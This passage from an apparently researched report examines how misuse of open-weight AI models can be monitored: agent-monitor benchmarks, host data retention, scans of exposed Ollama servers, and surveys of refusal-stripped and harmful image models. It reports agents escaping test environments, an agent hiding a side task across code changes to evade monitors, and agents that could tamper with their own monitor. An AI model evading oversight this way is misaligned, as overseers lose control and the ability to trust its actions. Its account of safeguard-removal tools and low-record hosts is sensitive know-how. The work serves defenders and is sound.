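Whether more context helped depended on what the monitor was asked. Reading the whole conversation raised the share of decomposition attacks caught from 78% to 94% or more. But on the injection track, the monitor that judged the tasks as a whole flagged at least 63% of harmless transcripts at any threshold that flagged anything. Those transcripts contain an attacker's instruction, and the monitor apparently reacted to it even though the agent had ignored it. Giving the monitor the same text but asking about the agent's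 current action almost eliminated these false alarms.

Whether such an alarm is false depends on who receives it. The freight firm may want to know that someone is sending its agent hostile emails, though it need not stop the agent's work. The same applies to refusals. Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 transcripts in which the agent refuses the harmful request, and most of the models judging actions flagged 28% to 48% of those where it refused at the first harmful step. They count these alarms as errors because the agent did no harm. A hosting company looking for misusers might value them, since a customer's request for help stealing passwords suggests bad intent even if the model refuses. Judging actions therefore suits a deployer supervising its own agent, while a host watching its customers also needs to judge their requests.

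### Alarms that come too early

The monitors caught most decomposition attacks, but they raised the alarm in the right period no more than half the time. Almost all the other alarms came too early. In the password example, the agent drafts the deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 25 counts as timely, but one at message 14 is too early. In a check of 21 early alarms, most were responses to preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful had happened.

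An early alarm is less serious than a late one because someone can still prevent the harm. If the benchmark accepted alarms up to four messages early, the share counted as in time would rise by 14 to 27 percentage points. But if the firm acts on an early alarm, it stops work or accuses someone on evidence that may have an innocent explanation.

The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best thresholds using the same transcripts on which they measured the results. When they chose the thresholds on separate transcripts instead, the share of decomposition attacks caught in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average for Gemma 4.

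One model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agent messages and tool responses that the benchmark added to existing material, so the transcripts may be more uniform than real ones. Language models also labelled the message where harm began in the decomposition attacks. In a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose the same message 67.5% of the time. The benchmark tests monitors against ready-made attacks, and Pramod and colleagues say that good results do not show a monitor would withstand someone trying to evade it.

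### The cost of reading everything

A monitor that reads each message once processes the transcript once. A monitor that rereads everything after each message processes far more. For a conversation of 72 messages with 200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), the first reads 14,400 tokens. The second reads 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 72), or 525,600, about 36 times as many. These message lengths are illustrative. Pramod and colleagues express the cost for a whole transcript as:

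Cost = input price × tokens read + output price × samples per check × tokens written per sample, added up over all checks

The researchers averaged five samples for each score from the models they ran themselves, which multiplies the second term by five. Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes each sample 10 to 100 times longer. A deployer can save money by checking only the agent's messages, or only those that would trigger an action.

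A smaller monitor is also cheaper, but how well it works depends on the attack. Performance is measured here by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. On the main decomposition transcripts, monitors that read everything kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. On injection attacks, the AUC of the monitor that judged actions fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the smallest. A firm whose agent reads emails from strangers therefore has reason to pay for the larger model.

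False alarms also take up staff time, but a deployer can check them more easily than a large host can. If the freight firm's agent processes 200 invoices a day, a false-positive rate of 10% gives at most 20 false alarms a day, which one clerk could check before the payments go out. The firm also knows its suppliers and can phone them.

### Who leaves a detector switched on

Casper and colleagues leave filters out of their list of safeguards specific to open-weight models because anyone with the weights can run a model without its detector. Greater accuracy would not make detectors work against a fraudster with a private copy of the model.

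The freight firm does not want to switch off its detector, because the detector protects it from other people. A stranger who emails a false invoice cannot reach the firm's software to disable the detector. A clerk who carelessly pastes a customer's passwords into a request cannot disable it either, as long as the firm controls the settings. The same is true of a hosting company and its customers.

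The agent itself is harder to guard against because, with enough access, it could interfere with its own monitor. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers had recently disclosed cases of agents escaping from test environments and hacking into outside systems. The firm should therefore run the detector under a separate account that the agent cannot alter. Payments should wait for the detector's approval and stop if the detector crashes.

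An agent could also split harmful work into small pieces. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent hid a side task across several changes to a program's code. Giving the monitors more history did not help, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught the task. The same problem arises when one agent divides a job among several others, since each may receive a piece that is harmless on its own. Pramod and colleagues recommend monitoring the agent that hands out the work, because its record contains every piece. A firm can do this if it runs that agent itself. If it rents one of the other agents from a supplier, it cannot monitor the rented agent's side of the work.

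## Evidence from hosting companies and internet scans

Outside the laboratory, evidence about how people use open-weight models comes mainly from companies that serve the models and keep some records of their customers' use, and from security researchers who search the internet for privately run models that strangers can connect to. The companies are much better placed to spot misuse, but many promise customers that they will store little of their requests or the models' answers.

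### What hosts and routers keep

A request to an open-weight model may pass through several companies. The routing service OpenRouter forwards each request to a company that hosts the chosen model. It advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 hosts, as Rašić notes in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (2026).

OpenRouter keeps metadata about every request, such as its length and how long the answer took. It keeps the text only if the customer agrees or if screening flags possible child sexual abuse material. It does not delete activity logs when asked. If the police asked about an account, the company could probably show which models the account had used and when, but usually not what the person had asked.

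The hosts behind the router have their own rules for handling data, which OpenRouter sorts into three groups. Hosts with zero data retention do not routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. Hosts with "safety retention" may store any request, but only to prevent abuse. The rest keep data for a stated period, and some train models on it. If OpenRouter cannot find out a host's policy, it assumes the host stores the data and trains on it.

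One host can therefore keep records of a model's use while another keeps none. Open-weight models on Google's Vertex cloud service fall under safety retention. LiveKit, which serves Google's open-weight Gemma, automatically applies zero retention to every model. Doubleword stores content by default, but customers can turn on zero retention for some of its services. OpenRouter publishes the hosts' policies so that customers can choose between them. That information might help a hospital protect its patients' privacy, but it could also help a fraudster find the host that keeps the fewest records.

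A host that retains no data can still screen requests by running a detector on each one while answering it, then discarding the request and the answer. OpenRouter announced that from 27 October 2026 it would screen all requests in this way, including those from zero-retention customers, for child sexual abuse material.

Zero retention keeps customers' content out of the logs that OpenAI uses to monitor abuse of its own service. A host without such logs can still block a single blatant request, but it cannot piece together weak signs of misuse over time. Intermediaries can make it even harder to link requests from the same user. DuckDuckGo, which offers private access to several companies' models, removes users' IP addresses before forwarding their prompts, so all the requests appear to come from DuckDuckGo.

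Companies publish their rules more readily than evidence that they enforce them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes developers' acceptable-use policies, which apply to users, from model behaviour policies, which are carried out through training or filters. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that OpenRouter reserves the right to scan uploaded files for malware and child abuse material without notice, suspend access and report files to the police. These terms do not show how often OpenRouter acts or what it finds.

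OpenRouter's table of host policies covers only data retention and training, so it doesn't show how well each host blocks misuse. To compare their safeguards, a researcher would have to send the same harmful test requests to every host of one model and record which hosts refused, blocked the request or closed the account.

### A hundred trillion tokens without the text

The largest published record of this kind of use is also from OpenRouter. *State of AI*, by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed metadata on more than 100 trillion tokens from billions of requests, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. The share has since grown. In 2026, Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimated that Chinese open models alone had passed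 half.

OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of the requests through a Google program that assigns topics, and gave Aubakirova and colleagues the resulting labels but never their text. Roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight use and programming 15–20%. The study has no category for misuse. A request for a program that steals passwords would probably count as programming, and the roleplay category includes all adult content.

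Even a classifier built to find misuse would find little in so small a sample. If 100 of 10 million daily conversations were harmful, as in the earlier example, a 0.25% sample would contain one harmful conversation every four days on average. The topic program also reads only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, about 250 tokens, while the average prompt had grown to more than 6,000 tokens by late 2025.

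The sample may also leave out the people who matter most for detection. According to the study, it included only users who agreed to share their data in return for a discount, and someone planning a crime has good reason to refuse. OpenRouter also samples other users' prompts anonymously, according to its current documentation.

OpenRouter represents hosted use better than use as a whole, though Aubakirova and colleagues describe it as representative of large-scale use. They found that small models, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, were losing share on OpenRouter. They also note that small models are the ones people most often host themselves, so total use of these models may have grown while their share there fell.

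### Hosts that did not know who was reading

Company policies are a poor guide to what happens to requests. Dragos, a security company, tested this between July and November 2026 by sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique fake secrets, including keys to an empty Amazon cloud account, so that if anyone tried to use a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from.

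Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that intruders had broken into three hosts and that some services ignored zero-retention settings. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that none of the hosts knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, and that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. Middlemen had also read prompts and passed them to companies that should never have received them.

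In response, OpenRouter dropped three hosts and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points through which hosts offer particular models, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Some of these actions were only precautions. By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three hosts, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter is now adapting the Dragos method to run its own regular checks and tracing network paths to find out whether hosts forward requests to others.

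Forwarding affects monitoring as well as privacy. If a host with a good detector sends its overflow to a host with none without disclosing it, a measure of coverage based on contracts will wrongly count those requests as monitored. The Dragos test can reveal such leaks but cannot estimate how common they are, because a thief who reads a prompt without trying the key goes undetected.

### How a scan finds a private model

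Self-hosted models send no records to a company, but some owners leave them open to the internet. Most published scans look for Ollama, a program for running models.

A computer on the internet has a numerical address, and its programs wait for connections at numbered ports. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The owner can open it to everyone by changing one setting, and its local interface requires no password, as Cornelißen explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). Strangers can then list the models, use them, or add new ones.

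A scanner tries to connect to one internet address after another. When a port answers, the scanner sends a short query and checks whether the reply looks like Ollama's. It can then request the list of models, with their sizes and stated abilities. Censys, a company that maps the internet, scans all 65,535 ports. More than a quarter of the Ollama installations it found were on ports other than the usual one, 11434.

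If the freight firm left its server open by mistake, a scan could record that the server had a copy of Heron, but it would not reveal the payments or any misuse by the firm's clerks. If the firm kept the default setting, the scan would find nothing. A scan would also miss the fraudster who disconnected a home computer before running Heron Free.

### 175,108 hosts in 293 days

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys on the longest of these scans. The resulting report, *Silent Brothers*, counts 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. A host here is a machine that answers a scan, which may be a home computer. Some hosts stayed online for months, but many appeared only briefly.

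| Times the scan found a host | Share of hosts | Approximate number | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 36% | 63,000 | Under 1% |
| 2 to 100 | 51% | 89,000 | About 23% |
| More than 100 | 13% | 23,000 | Nearly 76% |

The 76% measures how long hosts stayed reachable, because an observation means only that a host answered the scanner. An idle server that stays online all year produces more observations than a busy one that appears for a week. SentinelOne nevertheless describes the 23,000 hosts in the last row as generating most of the "activity", and SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* repeated the word.

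Long-lived hosts matter most to defenders because an attacker can return to them. SentinelOne identified about 5,000 highly capable ones, which were online 87% of the time on average. An attacker could use one without paying for electricity or passing through a company's abuse checks.

More than 48% of all hosts advertised the ability to use tools. SentinelOne treats this as evidence that people are connecting models to other systems, and considers tool use on an open server the most severe risk it found. The advertised ability means that a model can write a request to a tool, such as a command to open a file, but a scan does not show whether any program on that machine would carry it out. The share of open hosts whose models can actually use tools may therefore be much lower than 48%.

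At least 201 hosts, or about one in 900, used standard "uncensored" instructions, which tell a model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelOne calls this count a lower bound because the scan could read only instructions that the server revealed. The count is also a poor measure of misuse. A host's owner might be a novelist or a security tester, and a fraudster whose model had its safeguards removed would not need such instructions.

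Identifying the owners was harder. Depending on the method, the researchers could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts by network type, such as cloud company or home internet provider. SentinelOne describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous on this basis, which goes too far. The network operator may know who is using an unclassified address, while the person using an address classified as home internet can be unknown to everyone except the internet provider.

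Even where hosts are labelled by network type, the labels are uncertain. Under one classification, 56% of hosts were on fixed telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Under another, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and 32% were with the largest cloud companies.

### Why one day gives a smaller number

Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found about 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025, roughly an eighth of the number from the long scan. The two figures are compatible because hosts come and go, so a long scan counts many that are not online on any given day.

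The long scan's figures support this explanation. Its 7.23 million observations over 293 days average about 24,700 a day. If the scanner found each reachable host about once a day, roughly that many were reachable at a time, which is close to Censys's count. The cumulative figure may also count some computers more than once. Home internet providers often assign customers new addresses, and a scan that identifies hosts by address would count the same computer again after each change.

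Censys then looked for honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. More than half the hosts were on one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of those ran 49 or more services. No host at Hetzner, the next largest network, ran more than 26. A person running a model at home has no reason to offer 49 services, so Censys removed every host with more than 45, which left about 10,600.

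*Silent Brothers* does not describe a similar filter. Decoys tend to stay online, so they could make up a noticeable share of its 23,000 long-lived hosts.

Finally, Censys sent two prompts to every model listed on the 10,600 hosts, one about its purpose and one about its instructions. About 1,500 hosts responded to at least one. The others may have been too slow, short of memory or protected in some way that the scan did not detect. Censys therefore found 21,100, 10,600 or 1,500 open Ollama hosts in the same month, depending on the definition.

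### Later scans and decoys

Researchers have continued counting in 2026, but they count different things.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne and Censys | Over 293 days | Different Ollama hosts found at least once | 175,108 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Ollama hosts, before and after removing likely decoys | 21,100 and 10,600 |
| Mysterium VPN | Reported September 2026 | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769 |
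| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

Only 2% of the endpoints that Mysterium VPN found had a login barrier (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). Rapid7's lower figure does not show that exposure has fallen since 2025, because Rapid7 and Censys may have used different methods. Censys found that the number of exposed AI-related systems of all kinds grew by 63% in nine months (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). The number of exposed industrial control systems grew by only 4% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*).

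Rapid7's scan also found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%). When a stranger adds a model to an open server, the name appears in the server's list of models. On 3,091 of the 4,209, the list contained odd marker names such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which included the server's own address. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address. These traces suggest that strangers could change the servers, but they don't show what the strangers used them for. Someone who only asked an existing model to write fraudulent emails would leave nothing in the list.

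Decoy servers can record behaviour that scans miss. Vectoral, a fraud detection company, put 14 fake model servers online in late October 2026. Lenhard (2026) reports in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* that they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only checked what was on the server, for example by asking for the model list. Only 6% of the addresses, or about 680, asked a model to generate anything. Most of the traffic to an open server may therefore come from people and programs looking for servers, some of them probably researchers. Decoys show how strangers treat an open model, but not how its legitimate owner uses it.

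Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily scans for 15 programs that let AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Finding one of these programs is stronger evidence of intended hacking than finding Ollama, though security testers can use them lawfully. A careful criminal would keep the program's control page off the public internet, so the scans are most likely to catch testers and careless attackers.

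These sources cannot be added together to estimate coverage, because OpenRouter counts tokens, scans count machines, and decoys count visits. The number of exposed machines also doesn't indicate how much they are used, since each might process ten requests a year or ten million.

### Many owners and a few model families

SentinelOne concludes from its scan that responsibility for the models is spread across thousands of homes and server rooms, while their users depend on a few model families from a handful of developers. It calls this a governance inversion because traditional oversight assumes the opposite, that one company runs the service and many suppliers contribute to it.

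The scan supports the claim about dependence fairly well. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 ranked first, second and third whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days online. One compressed file format appeared on 48% of hosts, so a flaw in how models in that format process text could affect many unrelated owners at once.

However, the ranking probably understates the number of developers. The most common reply to Censys's question about instructions came from models whose output identified them as DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek is not among the five leading families that SecurityWeek lists. DeepSeek built the smaller versions of R1 on Qwen and Llama models, so a scan that groups models by their underlying design would count them under those names. The Llama count can therefore include models that Meta did not release and may know little about.

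Hosted use is also concentrated, but the leading models differ from those on exposed machines. In the OpenRouter study, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama accounted for about 71% of the tokens processed by the ten largest open-weight developers. Google, whose Gemma2 ranked third on exposed machines, came tenth. A regulator that used only OpenRouter's data to decide which models to test would underestimate how common Gemma is on exposed machines.

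Responsibility is also less scattered than the inversion suggests. The largest cloud companies host 32% of the exposed machines by one classification, and they can identify the customer, send a warning or shut the machine down. Censys noticed that several cloud companies publish guides to installing models on their servers, and these companies could make the guides safer. SentinelOne points out that security teams often have no contract or legal authority to act on a machine in someone's home.

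Developers cannot correct copies on other people's machines, but a warning about a widely used family is worth sending to every host and deployer.

### The privacy objection

A host that logs all 10 million conversations in the example stores 9,999,900 harmless ones to help it find 100 that are harmful. Some of the harmless ones will contain medical details, unpublished work or other people's secrets, and many customers chose open-weight models to avoid this kind of record.

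*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists threats to privacy and security among the barriers to monitoring. They wrote the report for NIST, the US standards agency, after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Removing names from a log may not make it anonymous, because timestamps and details of what someone did can still identify them. Privacy law and promises to customers can also prevent companies from sharing logs. Hosts would need to share logs to combine weak signs about one person.

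The objection is stronger because intruders can steal whatever a host stores. The Dragos findings show that deleting prompts afterwards is only a partial defence, because an intruder inside the host can read them as they arrive.

Scanning raises a smaller version of the same problem. Reading the list of models that a server shows to every visitor reveals little about its owner. Censys also sent prompts to the models, and some of the answers revealed private instructions their owners had written. Several servers provided mental health support. Censys did this to prove that the exposure was real, but anyone scanning only to warn owners can stop at the model list.

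One reply is to analyse conversations automatically and release only totals, as OpenRouter's topic program does. It processes text briefly in memory and reports how many requests fall into each category. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail in such systems. Totals could show that requests about a new kind of fraud had doubled in a month, which might be enough to warn banks, but they could not identify the account to ban.

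Companies could also keep only what a detector flags. OpenRouter and OpenAI both make an exception to zero retention for suspected child sexual abuse material, which they must report by law. That exception is narrow, and a reviewer can usually judge a flagged image by itself. A request for help with a payment program is much harder to judge by itself, because its purpose may become clear only from what the same person asks over the following week.

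OpenAI designed a system for that harder case after a dispute over how long AI companies should keep business customers' data. In August 2026 Anthropic required businesses that wanted its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the customer's storage, or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer's keys can unlock them. Automated systems search related conversations for patterns of misuse. If they find one, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, and the customer receives the full alert.

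This protects privacy by having the customer check the alerts. That suits the freight firm, which can search its own records to find out whether an employee or an agent caused the alert. It is less useful when the customer is the fraudster, who has no reason to share the records with OpenAI. OpenAI must then decide whether to close the account based on little more than a category and a severity score.

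OpenAI built the system for models on its own servers. A hosting company could offer something similar for open-weight models, because its customers' requests already pass through its machines. Someone who runs a model privately would have to choose to install the system and agree to send its alerts to an outsider.

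## Surveys of model-sharing platforms

People who run a model on their own machines usually have to download it first, and sharing platforms publish lists of the models they offer. Hugging Face alone has more than 3 million, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Researchers can use these lists to count the models that people have altered or advertised for harmful purposes, without reading anyone's conversations. They cannot see what happens to a model after someone downloads it.

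### Counting image models on eight platforms

The broadest survey covers text-to-image models, which turn a written description into a picture. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched Civitai, CivArchive, LiblibAI, Hugging Face, ModelScope, SeaArt, Shakker and TensorArt for models openly advertised for harmful services. They found 23,947 such models, dating from October 2022 to May 2026.

Laws on matters such as pornography differ between countries, so the researchers defined harm by the platforms' own rules. All eight platforms except CivArchive publish such rules. The researchers counted a service as harmful if at least one of those seven platforms prohibited or restricted it. Two experts sorted the rules independently, agreed closely, and arrived at ten categories with 17 subcategories.

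The search had three stages. The researchers first entered 99 keywords based on the rules, such as "weapon" and "nudify", into the platforms' search engines. They kept the 42,906 results that were complete models or LoRAs, which are small add-on files that change what a larger model draws. In the second stage, they used OpenAI's GPT-5 to identify text-to-image models from each candidate's description and sample images, which left 28,948. In the third, they used GPT-5 to compare each model's advertised capabilities with the 17 subcategories, and kept only the labels to which it gave its highest confidence score.

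Two people then checked 500 models from each of the last two stages. In the first sample, every model GPT-5 had accepted was a text-to-image model, but GPT-5 had missed about 10% of those it should have accepted. In the second sample, 88% of GPT-5's harm labels were correct, and it found 94% of the labels the checkers had assigned. Some mistakes came from misread warnings. For example, one description discouraged using the model for political manipulation, and GPT-5 took this to mean that the model was offered for that purpose.

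These checks cover only models that the keyword search found. They do not show how many models with bland descriptions it missed, so Wang and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound. But they also counted each version of a model separately, and each copy on another platform. The 23,947 is therefore better understood as a count of listings, which is larger than the number of different models.

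### What the listings advertise

The table shows the largest subcategories and two of the smaller ones. One listing can appear in several rows.

| What the listing advertises | Number of listings |
|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, angles or props | 17,499 |
| Explicit sexual content or fetishes | 9,623 |
| Copyrighted characters and other intellectual property | 9,065 |
| Sexual content in a realistic style | 5,934 |
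| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 949 |
| Likenesses of real people, including deepfakes | 935 |
| Cruel violence and abuse | 731 |
| Spam and deception | 58 |
| Illegal drugs and regulated goods | 14 |

The total does not measure danger, because a model that draws a film studio's cartoon character counts the same as one that makes sexual images of children. The second kind makes up under 5% of the listings but matters far more. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

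The count in the largest row also depends heavily on the definition. Only LiblibAI, ModelScope and SeaArt restrict sexualised poses. Civitai has 10,678 of the listings, more than any other platform, but does not restrict such poses, so many of those listings may break none of its rules.

A small number of listings can understate how often people make a kind of picture. There were only fourteen listings for drugs and regulated goods, but an ordinary image model may draw these well enough without special training.

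Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models produced what their listings advertised. They gave 34 harmful prompts to 170 of the listed models and to 18 of the general models they were made from. Another AI model scored the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the listed models averaged 3.42, or 3.49 with the trigger words their makers recommend. The general models averaged 3.07. The listed models' pictures were therefore somewhat more harmful, but the general models could already produce much of the same material.

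A general model was probably not trained on pictures of a particular private person, but someone can train a LoRA on that person's photographs. According to sixteen of the deepfake listings, their makers had used pictures from a named content creator's social media accounts.

About 95% of listings are LoRAs, which work only with a larger model. Of all listings, 73% are based on three families of larger models (Illustrious, the early versions of Stable Diffusion, and Pony). A researcher testing safeguards for image models could learn a lot from those three families.

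### Copies, bans and the move to CivArchive

CivArchive publishes descriptions of models with links to files on other sites, and mostly does not store the models itself. Its founders set it up to preserve access to models that Civitai and other platforms had deleted. One of the study's main findings is that 40.76% of the listings (9,760) were mirrored across platforms. CivArchive accounts for 85% of these, as all 8,318 of its listings are copies from elsewhere. On the other seven platforms together, only about 9% of listings are labelled as copies.

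Wang and colleagues also found 997 models that Civitai had removed but that were still available through CivArchive. These made up 11.99% of CivArchive's listings and about 4% of all listings in the study. Neither percentage measures how likely a removed model is to stay available, because calculating that requires the total number of models Civitai had removed, including those nobody saved.

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and many of its models appeared on CivArchive the next day. CivArchive had 62% of all the listings created on the eight platforms that month, and 79% of those were added on 24 April, which is almost half the month's total across all eight.

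The timing strongly suggests that the new rules prompted the copying. The models' makers stayed on Civitai, where they created 451 harmful listings in April and 446 in May, although Wang and colleagues call the copying a migration. Because so many models were copied in one day, a few archivists may have done it rather than thousands of individual makers.

The following month, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment companies. It gave uploaders a short notice period before removing the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and put them on Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found them. Advance notice is fair to uploaders, but in this case it also gave users time to copy the models.

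Hugging Face also stores files for CivArchive, whose upload guide directs people there. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to 942 repositories, the folders in which Hugging Face keeps models. About 80% of these repositories had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad models, and users have little reason to report a file with no description.

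The archive should also be easier to find because only 424 accounts had uploaded those 3,820 files, few enough for a team of moderators to review by hand. Platforms could exchange digital fingerprints of files they had banned and search for exact copies. Any small change to a file gives it a new fingerprint, so finding altered copies requires statistical tests that identify which model a file was derived from.

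Some makers use one platform's stricter moderation against stolen copies of their models. Four of them added a long string of unrelated, politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models. If someone copies a description to a platform that censors such phrases, the platform may automatically remove the copy. The makers can also find stolen copies by searching for the phrases.

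Links in the descriptions can connect listings that look unrelated. The largest group that Wang and colleagues found had 668 listings on three platforms, nearly all joined by two shared documents. One was an order form with prices for new models, and the other listed 914 completed commissions. A moderator checking one listing at a time would see a single sexual or copyright-infringing model and miss the business behind it.

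Some of these models run on a hosting company's servers instead of private machines. Runware offered 3,928 of the listed models this way and could monitor their use, but it does not publish how often customers use them.

### Language models that no longer refuse

For language models, researchers have mainly counted derivatives on Hugging Face that no longer refuse harmful requests. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models, or about 1.7%. These were built on 67 types of model and averaged 15,461 downloads each. The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

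Those figures include more than just models whose safeguards have been removed. The most downloaded model in the survey, with 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original release that the French company Mistral had not trained to refuse harmful requests. It accounts for about 11% of all the downloads that the survey attributes to uncensored models.

A later survey, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), separated originals from copies. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that known prolific uploaders had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories. GPT-5 then rejected about 30% of them and divided the remaining 12,360 into four groups:

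| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

Two thirds of the repositories are compressed copies. If one person uploads Heron Free and others publish ten compressed copies of it, this survey counts eleven repositories. The copies still make the model's spread harder to limit, because they run on cheaper computers and stay online if Hugging Face removes only the original.

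A third figure comes from a November 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. Heretic is a tool for removing refusals.

The three totals do not form a trend because the first survey included models that had never had safeguards, the second counted repositories, and the third counted tags. If uploaders had kept adding 872 models a month after March 2025, and none had disappeared, the first survey's method would have given more than 25,000 by September 2026. Someone would have to repeat one method at regular intervals to find out whether the number is growing.

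The same tag can also cover different kinds of models. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) describes "uncensored" versions of the two models, released in July 2026, that answer questions on censored topics but still refuse harmful requests. Their intended users include researchers and journalists. A search for "uncensored" would find these models along with ones advertised for writing ransomware.

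The surveys show that versions of capable models with their safeguards removed appear quickly. Raschka dates the public release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to 4 November 2026. Stokel-Walker's article, published a week later, mentions an uploader already advertising an "unrestricted" version.

### What the platforms look for

Hugging Face's written rules are fairly strict. They forbid content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' copy, *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Before publishing, uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their content to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can remove files and suspend accounts. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by 21 October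 2026.

Nvidia, the chip company, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that it would continue to support open models from every developer. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is looking into whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. The deal had not closed by 4 December, and Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

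The security company Protect AI scans files on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scans protect people who download the files, but a model that will write ransomware on request could still pass, because its files may contain no malicious code.

Hugging Face depends largely on user reports to find models that break its other rules. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, when a user reports a repository, the site opens a public discussion where others can see the complaint and add to it. But a woman who finds a model trained to make sexual images of her may not want to complain in public.

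Models of real people are in principle an easier case, because the platform can ask whether the person agreed. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* puts consent at the centre of its rules, including consent to how people's identities are represented. But a reporter found dozens of models on the site explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A check of individual file names would have missed one video model, whose name did not mention pornography but whose directory contained many models clearly meant for making it.

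In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven produced fake nude pictures without the testers having to bypass any safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Wang and colleagues' 621 Hugging Face listings don't include such tools, because they excluded models that only edit existing pictures. Nine tools are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the test shows that a platform can find harmful tools by testing them itself instead of waiting for reports.

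GitHub, where programmers share code, judges a project by its context. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy lists the evidence GitHub may consider, such as how a project is configured and marketed, which sites it links to, and what help its maintainers give users. When a developer asked about research, GitHub staff replied that the policy would not generally prohibit uncensored models or code for making them, but would prohibit projects made specifically to produce disinformation or sexual images of people without their consent.

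### One removal and the argument over the rest

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 with the words "for offensive cyber" in its name. Stokel-Walker found another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader still available, without those words in its name. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader said the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different uploader's GLM-5.3 derivative was also still available, although its description said it was built for offensive cybersecurity and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

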